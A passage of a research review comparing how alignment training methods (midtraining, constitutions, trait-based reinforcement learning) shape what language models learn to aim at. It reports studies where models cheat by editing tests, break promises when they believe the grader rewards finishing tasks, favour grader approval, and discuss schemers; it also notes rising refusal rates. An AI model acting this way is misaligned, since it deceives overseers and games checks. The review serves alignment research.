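The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, training on the conversations alone removed 40 of the 54 points, and adding the documents removed another 7. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results for Qwen2.5 (48% without the documents and 3% with them). For Qwen3, they measured 14.0% without the documents and 10.7% with them, a difference of 3.3 points, or about half the original 7.

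The documents could also replace the reasoning in the conversations. On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning did better than training only on conversations with reasoning. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions and would therefore rather not train the model on what its reasoning should look like.

These results don't show that midtraining beats deliberative alignment as OpenAI practises it, because the comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning stage.

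The order of training may also matter. Li and colleagues normally apply midtraining to a base model, before it has learned to be an assistant, but in this experiment they applied it to finished assistants to find out whether the method would work on production models. A reader of the work argued that a model with no idea of itself might come to believe that it is an AI with the characteristics in the document, while a model that already knows it is an AI might conclude that its developers want it to display those characteristics, and play along. The email test can't distinguish these two outcomes.

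### Convergence near zero

Li and colleagues then varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. A Qwen2.5 model trained without the documents needed about 40 times as many conversations to match one trained with them. For Qwen3, the factor was about 10 if the conversations included reasoning and 60 if they didn't.

With enough conversations that included reasoning, the Qwen3 model without documents caught up, and both versions did almost no harm. This made them the same in one sense, because two models that each do harm in 1% of the tests must agree on whether to do harm in at least 98% of them, whatever happens inside them.

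This kind of agreement is easy to reach when one answer is right in almost every case. Both versions could score close to zero on the email test even if harder scenarios would lead one to do harm 2% of the time and the other 30%. Li and colleagues also report the convergence only for Qwen3, from one training run for each amount of data. They suspect that midtraining may add little once a model has had extensive training in reasoning.

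Researchers can look for a hidden difference between the two versions by comparing how they respond to bad data. Baines and colleagues did this by replacing some of about 10,000 conversations with ones that violate the specification. With 2% replaced, Qwen2.5 did harm in 31% of tests with the documents and 65% without them. With 20% replaced, the version with the documents did harm in 67% of tests, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the conversations were bad.

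In both models, the version with documents did less harm at every proportion of bad data. For Qwen3 this is suggestive, because the two versions had similar scores when all the data was good. Nobody has reported the same test on the versions trained with 80,000 conversations, where the scores converged.

(Li and colleagues had reported a much gentler rise for Qwen2.5. However, their curve starts at about 50% harm for a model that they elsewhere put at 5%, so it had little room to rise.)

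### What 164 examples can undo

Baines and colleagues also built a more controlled version of the cheese experiment. They invented a trading port where AI clerks assign crews to voyages. The port's charter ranks qualified crews by criteria such as how few voyages they have had this year, and it never mentions cost. A clerk can either follow the charter or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

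The researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of the two kinds of clerk. They then fine-tuned each version on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. On test assignments where the two conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had a much stronger effect here than in the cheese replication.

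Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

Baines and colleagues present this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but a model that fits its data would also be expected to behave this way. The 164 new assignments fit a clerk who seeks profit but not one who follows the charter, and the other 8,028 fit both. The documents give the model an initial leaning toward the charter, and the only examples that distinguish the two clerks all count against it. Still, the result should worry developers, because their training data always contains some mistakes.

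The charter models with and without the 164 examples were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both gave accurate answers about the charter's clauses, and their stated preferences favored following rules over making profits about equally often. A developer who only asked them about their values would have concluded that they shared an objective.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

Written specifications differ in how much they explain. Anthropic's constitution for Claude leans towards explaining values, because Anthropic hopes a model with good judgement will handle cases the constitution's writers didn't foresee. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the document covers both background values and rules. Developers have mostly argued for these choices on philosophical grounds.

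Li and colleagues wrote and compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and reasons behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The third was as long as the second. They taught each specification to Qwen models, first with documents and then with conversations, using the same number of tokens for all three.

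Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The two differed most clearly in policy misuse, the researchers' term for when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The table shows how often this occurred.

| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

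Reasons probably help because they rule out some readings of a rule, just as knowing why a town council banned vehicles helps a judge decide whether the ban covers tricycles. Judged by their effects on the models, the three specifications were different, even though they contain the same core rules and a developer might think of the longer ones as clearer versions of the short one.

Baines and colleagues also ran a harder test, of whether a model will follow a rule that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. The port's charter has seven clauses that can decide an assignment. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples, which this time always followed the charter, covered only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model without charter documents. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and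 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, so some of the apparent learning from descriptions was learning from examples in the documents.

The same team invented "Python 4", a fictional programming language with odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning models on code that used four of the rules made them less likely to use four others that they had learned from documents. Partial demonstrations may teach a model that the rest of a specification doesn't apply. That would be a serious problem for developers who rely on documents to cover what their examples leave out.

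Other laboratories' results are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) found that examples explaining why a response is appropriate work better than examples that only show the right action. Anthropic also found that training on documents about the constitution improved behaviour in unfamiliar agent tasks, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on conversations to give it new traits, and credited the conversations with making the traits hold in unfamiliar situations.

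OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. Training on synthetic articles shifted models' answers to multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems in the expected direction, though by less than in earlier work. But Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI found the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training and saw no clear benefit on more realistic tests.

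### Four constitutions taught by one procedure

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, kept the procedure the same and changed the ethics. They wrote four constitutions of ten articles each:

- The **consequentialist** constitution judges actions by their outcomes.
- The **deontological** constitution, based on Kant, forbids certain acts whatever the benefits.
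- The **virtuous** constitution, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, asks the assistant to pursue excellence and exercise its own judgement.
- The **subordinate** constitution, adapted from Aristotle's account of natural slavery, tells the assistant to leave all ultimate goals to humans.

The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small open model they had trained for helpfulness but not for safety. They applied the first stage of constitutional AI, using a larger model to rewrite the answers according to one of the constitutions. For every constitution, they used the same requests and the same number of examples (500 on safety and 500 on ordinary helpfulness).

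The rewritten answers often gave the same recommendation for different reasons. When one user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the answers under all four constitutions were refusals. The reason given was the harm this would cause in the consequentialist version, the co-worker's dignity in the deontological version, the assistant's own integrity in the virtuous version, and workplace harmony in the subordinate version.

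For each constitution, the researchers trained one model on a broad range of harmful requests, one on harassment alone and one on illegal acts alone. They removed harassment examples that also involved chemical or biological weapons, and checked that no examples of illegal acts involved misinformation, so they could test how far the training carried over to those subjects. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The original model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of them.

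| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Narrow training made every model much safer in all areas. Del Pinal and colleagues call this "emergent alignment", by analogy with earlier findings that narrow training in bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general.

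The ranking also changed, with the virtuous model safest after broad training and the consequentialist model safest after training on harassment alone. On misinformation, the broadly trained virtuous, deontological and consequentialist models all had harm rates between 3% and 5%. After training on illegal acts alone, the rates were 13% for the virtuous model, 15% for the deontological model and 24% for the consequentialist model. A developer who chose between these constitutions by their scores on familiar cases could therefore choose one that does worse on unfamiliar cases.

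The changes may partly reflect chance. After harassment training, the consequentialist model leads by 3.5 percentage points, or about 8 requests out of 240. The researchers sampled five answers to each request, and their significance test treats all five as independent, although a model's answers to the same request tend to be alike. They also seem to have trained only one model for each condition, so another run might produce a different order. The gap on misinformation is larger, but the benchmark has only 54 misinformation requests.

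HarmBench can't show whether the models learned different ethics, because all four constitutions usually recommend refusing. So Del Pinal and colleagues gave the models 360 statements about ethics and asked whether they would say such things themselves. The table shows how often models trained on two of the constitutions sided with utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, and with deontology.

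| Model | Sided with utilitarianism | Sided with deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, broad training | 82% | 13% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% |
| Deontological, broad training | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |

After broad training, the harm rates of these two models differed by only 1.5 points, but their views on ethics were almost opposite. So two specifications can produce nearly equal safety scores while teaching models to give quite different justifications. Those justifications might lead to different actions when breaking a promise would do a lot of good.

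The other two constitutions gave less clear results. The original model's answers already favored virtue ethics 93% of the time, which left little room for the virtuous constitution to increase that share. The broadly trained subordinate model gave mostly hedged answers. Its answers favored deference to authority 33% of the time, compared with 57% for the original model, but openly rejected deference only 5% of the time.

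Del Pinal and colleagues argue that training on refusals brought out a coherent ethical character the model learned in pretraining. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation, because the training answers state the ethical theories outright. The deontological answer about the co-worker, for example, includes the claim that the rightness of actions does not "depend on whether they produce beneficial outcomes". A model trained on hundreds of such answers could agree with similar statements because it has picked up the vocabulary. Testing what the models do in a dilemma, with no mention of ethics, would be more informative.

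### Rewarding traits without teaching a document

OpenAI has tried to improve a model's values without a constitution or documents about values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They took these from recurring concerns in alignment research. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that each tested one trait in one of twelve fields, including health, law and engineering.

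Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a manager wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brighter for a visitor who arrives in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. Any update it proposes is limited to a few robots that are charging and includes conditions for aborting.

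The researchers replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard run of reinforcement learning with these conversations. They compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of computing power but only the standard data. On 53 tests of alignment, safety and health that the team had not used in training, Jagadeesh and colleagues found:

- The trait-trained model did better on 44 tests, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.
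- After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant.
- Three tests showed a significant decline.

Training on conversations about some fields also improved results in others. When the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 other tests. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained on conversations that excluded health and science still improved on tests about health.

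The most informative control used the same conversations about difficult ethical situations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The control model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Since the conversations were the same, the gains must have come from the criteria for rewarding answers.

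Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Its improvement on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations makes this less likely, though the average gain there was only 3.6 points.

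The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, to see whether good behaviour would last. A general measure of alignment fell by 0.08 for the trait-trained model and by 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. Trait training seems to have provided the durability that midtraining lacked in the port experiment, but the standard 95% of the data might account for the difference, since the comparison model wasn't trained on that either.

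A constitution is meant to describe what a developer wants its model to value. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that their traits don't settle which values AI should have, and, unlike the text of Claude's constitution, the trait descriptions affect the model only through the conversations and the rewards. Their method most resembles the second stage of constitutional AI, but in that stage a randomly drawn principle has to fit whatever request comes up. OpenAI's graders use criteria written for each case, so they have less to interpret. But the model gets no general account of what to do when two traits conflict, and has to learn this from the cases.

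The model trained on the fifteen traits also scored higher on OpenAI's test of compliance with the Model Spec, although the added data did not target that document. When two specifications overlap enough, training towards one can improve compliance with the other, which is another reason not to infer from a model's score which specification it was trained to follow.

### Changing the specification and the route together

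Each of these experiments compares models that differ in a particular respect, which limits what it can show about whether two methods share an objective.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | the values described in the documents | the fine-tuning examples and algorithm |
| A model's replacement | whether documents came before the conversations | the specification and the conversations |
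| Rules and reasons | the content of the specification | the training stages and number of tokens |
| Four constitutions | the constitution | the requests and the procedure |
| Traits and general helpfulness | the criteria for rewards | the conversations, algorithm and computing power |

Four of the five comparisons change the specification, or at least the part of it that reaches the model. Only the replacement experiment changes the route, but it also changes the content, because the 41 million tokens of documents contain explanations that a model trained only on the conversations may never have seen. The gap between the two routes might narrow if developers added the same explanations to the conversations, since *Teaching Claude why* found that explanations improve examples too.

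Researchers would have to teach several specifications by several routes and compare every combination to separate the two influences. Baines and colleagues come closest to this. They took a version of Google's Gemma 4 with charter documents and a control version without them, and trained both on assignments where the charter and profit favor the same choice, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points. After reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and both versions usually chose the cheapest crew.

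The model had learned the charter's contents but didn't reliably act on them. When it could reason before choosing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it could have learned only from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The rewards can't have favoured profit directly, because every correct assignment satisfied both rules. One possible explanation is that finding the cheapest crew is easier than applying a charter with several clauses. A model that tries both would then be right more often when it looks for the cheapest crew, and reinforcement learning would strengthen that habit. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answer every time, so it gives the easier rule no such advantage.

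Baines and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the result comes from one artificial task and mostly single training runs. If the result holds more widely, developers can't rank two routes once and apply the ranking to every specification. Two routes might teach a simple rule equally well, but only one might teach a complicated rule when an easier rule earns the same reward.

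## Attempts to identify the objective a trained model has learned

Baines and colleagues could tell which rule their port clerks had learned because they knew both candidate rules and could invent assignments on which the two would lead to different choices. A model trained on a real specification might have learned any of many rules that fit its training, and a test that distinguishes two of them may not distinguish others. Even unlimited data on a model's choices can be consistent with many different reward functions.

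The grader's approval is an especially hard objective to rule out. Developers can usually expose a bad proxy by adding training cases where it fails, such as mazes with blue doors, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those cases too.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the objective it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model saved during training. On tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, two of these versions produced it in 30–32% of transcripts. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to what it finally does.

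### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, therefore change what a model believes and watch how its behaviour changes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A typical experiment has four steps:

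1. The researchers describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on about 9,200 synthetic documents set in the first world, such as memos and news articles, and another copy on documents set in the second.
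3. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. They count how often each copy uses comprehensions and subtract one rate from the other.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of tasks and the second in 10%, the model is following the grader. If the figures are reversed, it is following users.

The researchers put the preferences in training documents because models tend to treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. When they stated the preferences in a prompt to GPT-5.5, it recognised the contrast between them as a test and wrote code in the users' style. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

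An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference at a time, and it failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law and started using comprehensions. Describing two parties with opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

To check the method, the researchers built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was meant to serve users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for the chosen party in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the attempts that satisfied that party. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that satisfying the party looked like its own goal, and fine-tuned a copy on the results.

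On short Python tasks, the method recovered all three targets. For example, the model built to serve the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The full check covered four kinds of task and three style choices, and compared each model's target with the other two parties and with European law as a control. Of the 36 average gaps, 33 favoured the intended target. The other three came from the model built to serve users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four kinds of task.

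Højmark and colleagues blame this model's training, not the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and separate tests showed that serving users was the least firmly learned of the three aims. Training did move the model towards serving users, but a researcher who didn't know its history would have concluded from those three kinds of task that it served the grader, and might have been right. The method therefore seems better at detecting how training has changed a model than at identifying its main aim.

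The researchers also tested models that had not been built to please a particular party. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by an average of 33 points, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, by 2. Redwood Research had trained versions of both models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and these had learned to cheat by editing the tests. They favoured the grader by 86 and 15 points respectively. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the training seems to have taught a more general sensitivity to graders.

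The results for o3 come from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
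|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. If a developer had tested it only while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it would have nearly always kept its word. The gap also widened on a task about falsifying reports and on average across 14 coding tests, though some of those tests showed little or no increase.

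These two versions come from the same training run, yet they respond very differently to the same change in beliefs. The result of comparing two training methods may therefore depend on when each run stopped.

The method can compare only the parties that researchers think to include. Højmark and colleagues didn't include the Model Spec, for instance, which might influence a model more than any of the parties they tested. A model that doesn't respond is also hard to interpret. It may be indifferent to the grader, or it may have failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some of the more complex environments.

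### Comparing a policy with known decision rules

In a small enough task, researchers can calculate exactly how a model would act under different aims. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) use such a task in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* The model has to identify a hidden answer from four possibilities, and it can make a limited number of calls to six tools that give noisy evidence. It earns a reward for a correct answer, and each call reduces that reward.

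A simplified example shows why planning matters. Suppose the answers A1, A2, B1 and B2 are equally likely. One tool identifies the group, A or B, with 80% accuracy. A second always tells A1 from A2 if the answer is in group A, but reports one of those two at random if it is in group B. A third always tells B1 from B2 if the answer is in group B, but reports one of those two at random if it is in group A.

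With one call, the group tool gives a 40% chance of answering correctly and either of the other tools gives 50%, so a model that treats every call as its last will not start with the group tool. But with two calls, starting with the group tool and then using the tool for the indicated group gives an 80% chance, while starting with either of the other tools gives at most 62.5%.

Wu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the full task with different training signals. One signal rewarded only the final outcome. Another rewarded each step for immediate progress, based on how certain the answer was given the evidence so far. A third added step-by-step rewards to the outcome reward through potential shaping, which doesn't change which actions are best. Other models learned to imitate a perfect planner.

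Wu and colleagues compared the models with several decision rules. The full planner considers every possible sequence of calls and results. A one-step rule called the knowledge gradient chooses the call that would most improve the chance of a correct answer if no more calls followed. The two rules often lead to the same choice, so the researchers searched for situations where the choices differ and fixed a set of 1,024 before testing any model. The table shows averages over five training runs for each signal.

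| Training signal | Chose the full planner's action | Chose the one-step rule's action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Reward for each step | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Adjusted reward for each step | 87.9% | 8.8% |
| Imitation of the planner | 93.4% | 4.3% |

A linear probe could recover the probabilities of the four answers with similar accuracy from the models trained on outcomes and those trained on immediate progress, so both had learned about equally well what the evidence implied. But they used this information differently. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of remaining calls from two to four and left the evidence unchanged, the full planner shifted about 20% of its probability to different actions. The models trained on outcomes shifted 19%, and those trained on immediate progress shifted 2%.

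Results with the adjusted reward are some of the best evidence that different training signals can teach the same policy. The adjusted reward scores each step differently from the outcome reward, but the models trained on the two signals agreed with the planner almost equally often. They could still have disagreed with each other in up to 23.4% of cases if they departed from the planner in different situations. Comparing the two models directly would settle whether they learned the same policy.

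The result also depends on which rules are on the list. Wu and colleagues later added a rule that plans two calls ahead. They measured the distance between two policies as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The models trained on outcomes were 0.043 from the full planner, 0.081 from the two-call rule and 0.182 from the one-step rule. If the list had contained only the one-step and two-call rules, the method would have selected the two-call rule. Wu and colleagues say that their method finds the closest rule on a list but doesn't identify a unique algorithm inside the model.

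The pattern also appeared in a small Qwen language model given plain-English descriptions of the tools, including wordings not used in training. However, the researchers could calculate the best action in every situation, which nobody can do for a specification that requires honesty or kindness.

### Using internal representations to predict how values spread

Another approach is to look inside a model for signs of how its values are connected. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns. They trained a separate model on each value and measured how this affected its behaviour on the others.

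The experiment used four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families and two training methods, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The supervised fine-tuning data consisted of 5,000 generated example conversations for each of the 66 values. The DPO data consisted of 4,000 comparisons for each of 49 values, collected from public datasets that contained too little data on the other 17. Separate models were trained for each combination of base model, method and value, which gave 460 trained models.

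Liu and colleagues tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They scored the effect of training on each value as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. For example, if training on honesty raises a model's average score for respecting users' choices from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.5, because the score has risen half the way to 1. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is −0.5, because it has fallen half the way to 0.

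They then tried to predict these effects using the models from before this training. For each value, a model wrote some responses that supported it and others that opposed it. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector for the value. If two values' vectors point in similar directions, training on one value should also strengthen the other.

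The best predictions from activations had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the actual effects, while predictions from the wording of the values reached only 0.05. Two values can therefore sound alike in a specification and have little connection in a model's behaviour. No method of this kind could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect another more than the reverse. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so developers can't yet rely on the vectors to predict what a model will learn.

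The vectors also came from models that had not yet learned the value, so they don't show what the trained models aim at. The pattern of side effects from training is better evidence. If two methods teach a model the same value, they should have similar side effects on its other values. Liu and colleagues found that these patterns had correlations between 0.87 and 0.94 when they used the same method on different base models, but between 0.60 and 0.69 when they used different methods on the same base model.

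Changing the method therefore altered the side effects more than changing the model did. This is evidence that the two methods didn't teach the same thing, but the training algorithm wasn't the only difference between them. Supervised fine-tuning started from a base model and used new synthetic conversations, while DPO started from a model already trained to follow instructions and used existing comparisons. Liu and colleagues emphasise the similarities, and a correlation above 0.6 does suggest that the methods have much in common.

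Researchers trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. To test how firmly each resulting model held its values, they inserted a reply that violated one of them into a conversation and asked the model to continue. Models were more likely to return to their values when the vectors representing those values were similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity in wording had no clear effect. A specification may therefore be easier to teach firmly, whichever training method developers use, if the model represents its values in similar ways.

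### Models that may have no single objective

All of this research could be looking for something that doesn't exist. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing and how much from inconsistency. They run a model at least 30 times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

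Suppose a coding agent's work passes a certain test in 70% of runs. Its error is 0.30, its squared bias is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so inconsistency accounts for 70% of the error. If the agent fails every time, inconsistency accounts for none of the error.

Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, inconsistency made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

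However, inconsistent errors don't show that a model has no aim. Many of these tests measured whether answers were correct, so the variation may reflect limited skill or uncertainty about facts.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests preferences more directly. Earlier research had found that language models' choices fit a consistent ranking of outcomes, and that the fit improved as models grew. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from that research and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between each version and an unrelated outcome. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one.

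GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons with reasoning turned off and 58.6% with it turned on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both cases, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. The standard is strict in that a model fails if its rate of choosing the better version drops from 50% to 48%, but lenient in that a model passes if it ignores the improvements and always chooses at the same rate.

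According to a review of earlier work in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), models show structured priorities when values conflict, but those priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half of the questions in a subjective task when asked each question five times. The task was to predict which emoji goes with a tweet, so this is weak evidence about values.

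Researchers may be able to compare two training methods without finding a single objective in either model. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. On this view, researchers can compare how two models' behaviour would change if the consequences changed, even if each model has several conflicting aims. For example, if one model keeps a promise in 70% of cases but only 30% when the grader stops rewarding honesty, researchers can check whether the other model's rate falls by the same amount. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation.

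This reply works for comparisons, but it loses part of what people mean by "objective". Dispositions include mistakes, as Kripke pointed out with the example of a person who always forgets to carry when adding. A model may fail to respond to a changed incentive because it doesn't care about the incentive, hasn't noticed the change, or can't work out what to do.

### What would count as the same learned objective

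None of the three main studies uses two training methods on the same base model with the same specification and then tests whether the resulting models learned the same objective. Their designs suggest what such a test would need.

Researchers would start with two models that follow the specification about equally well. They would list the aims each model might have learned, including the specified values, the grader's approval and simpler habits that earn the same reward. Before seeing any results, they would choose changes in beliefs or consequences that should lead to different behaviour depending on the model's aim. They would need to confirm that both models had absorbed each change, and that the test could distinguish models built to have different aims.

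The strongest result would be that the two models respond to every change in the same direction and by nearly the same amount. A natural standard for "nearly" is the difference between repeated runs of a single method. If models from different methods differ no more than models from the same method, the choice of method has had no detectable effect. The result would be more convincing if it also held in situations the researchers hadn't used to develop the test, and if the models still matched after the same further training.

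A small test can miss a large difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Højmark and colleagues used about 300 samples for each honesty result. Comparing two models' gaps involves four such results, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points if the rates are near 50%. With 3,000 samples per result, it would be about 4 points.

Two models could behave the same way for different reasons. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and a schemer that seeks approval to protect some other goal would respond in the same way to new information about what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, researchers would have to convince both models that the grader's judgement could no longer affect that other goal, and see whether either stopped trying to please the grader.

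## What deployed models show about following published specifications

Højmark and colleagues could investigate what a model aimed at because they could retrain copies of it. People outside AI companies can usually only send prompts to a released model and read its answers, but they can compare those answers with the developer's published specification. Two teams did this on a large scale in 2025.

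Such comparisons hold nothing constant. Claude, GPT and Gemini models differ in their original training text, size, specification and training methods, all at once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them.

| Value | What it requires of the model |
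|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | respect firm safety boundaries and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain |
| Human agency | strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Care | attend to the people affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work |

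A chain of command determines whose instructions prevail. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the Spec can contain top-level rules. Users can explicitly override some of the other principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden without an explicit instruction. The red-line principles from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which treat human safety and human rights as paramount, have not changed.

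Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 revision of OpenAI's Spec widened the contrast between the Spec's rules and the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution, because it cut back material that encouraged the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described the deleted material as style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style.

Documents with different wording can lead to the same conduct. If a user is about to send an angry email, the Spec allows GPT to point out that the user might regret it, but leaves the decision to them. A model trained to have the character of a considerate friend would probably do the same, so this case wouldn't show which document a model had learned from.

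### Making models choose between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that would reveal such differences. They randomly sampled 150,000 pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had observed in Claude's conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that put the two values in conflict, plus versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

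The researchers gave the requests to five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used this scale to score the replies. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. At their threshold of 1.5, at least two models must differ by three or more points, the distance from neutral to either extreme.

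Models from four companies answered 300,000 varied requests that were meant to divide them. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, including more than 70,000 that divided most of the models. The models gave similar answers to the remaining requests, roughly a quarter of the total.

Models trained to follow the same document also disagreed. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests on which OpenAI's five models strongly disagreed. To test whether the Model Spec was responsible for the disagreement, they sampled 1,000 requests from each of three groups and had three language models judge the answers against the full document. An answer failed if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

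| Requests | All five OpenAI models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
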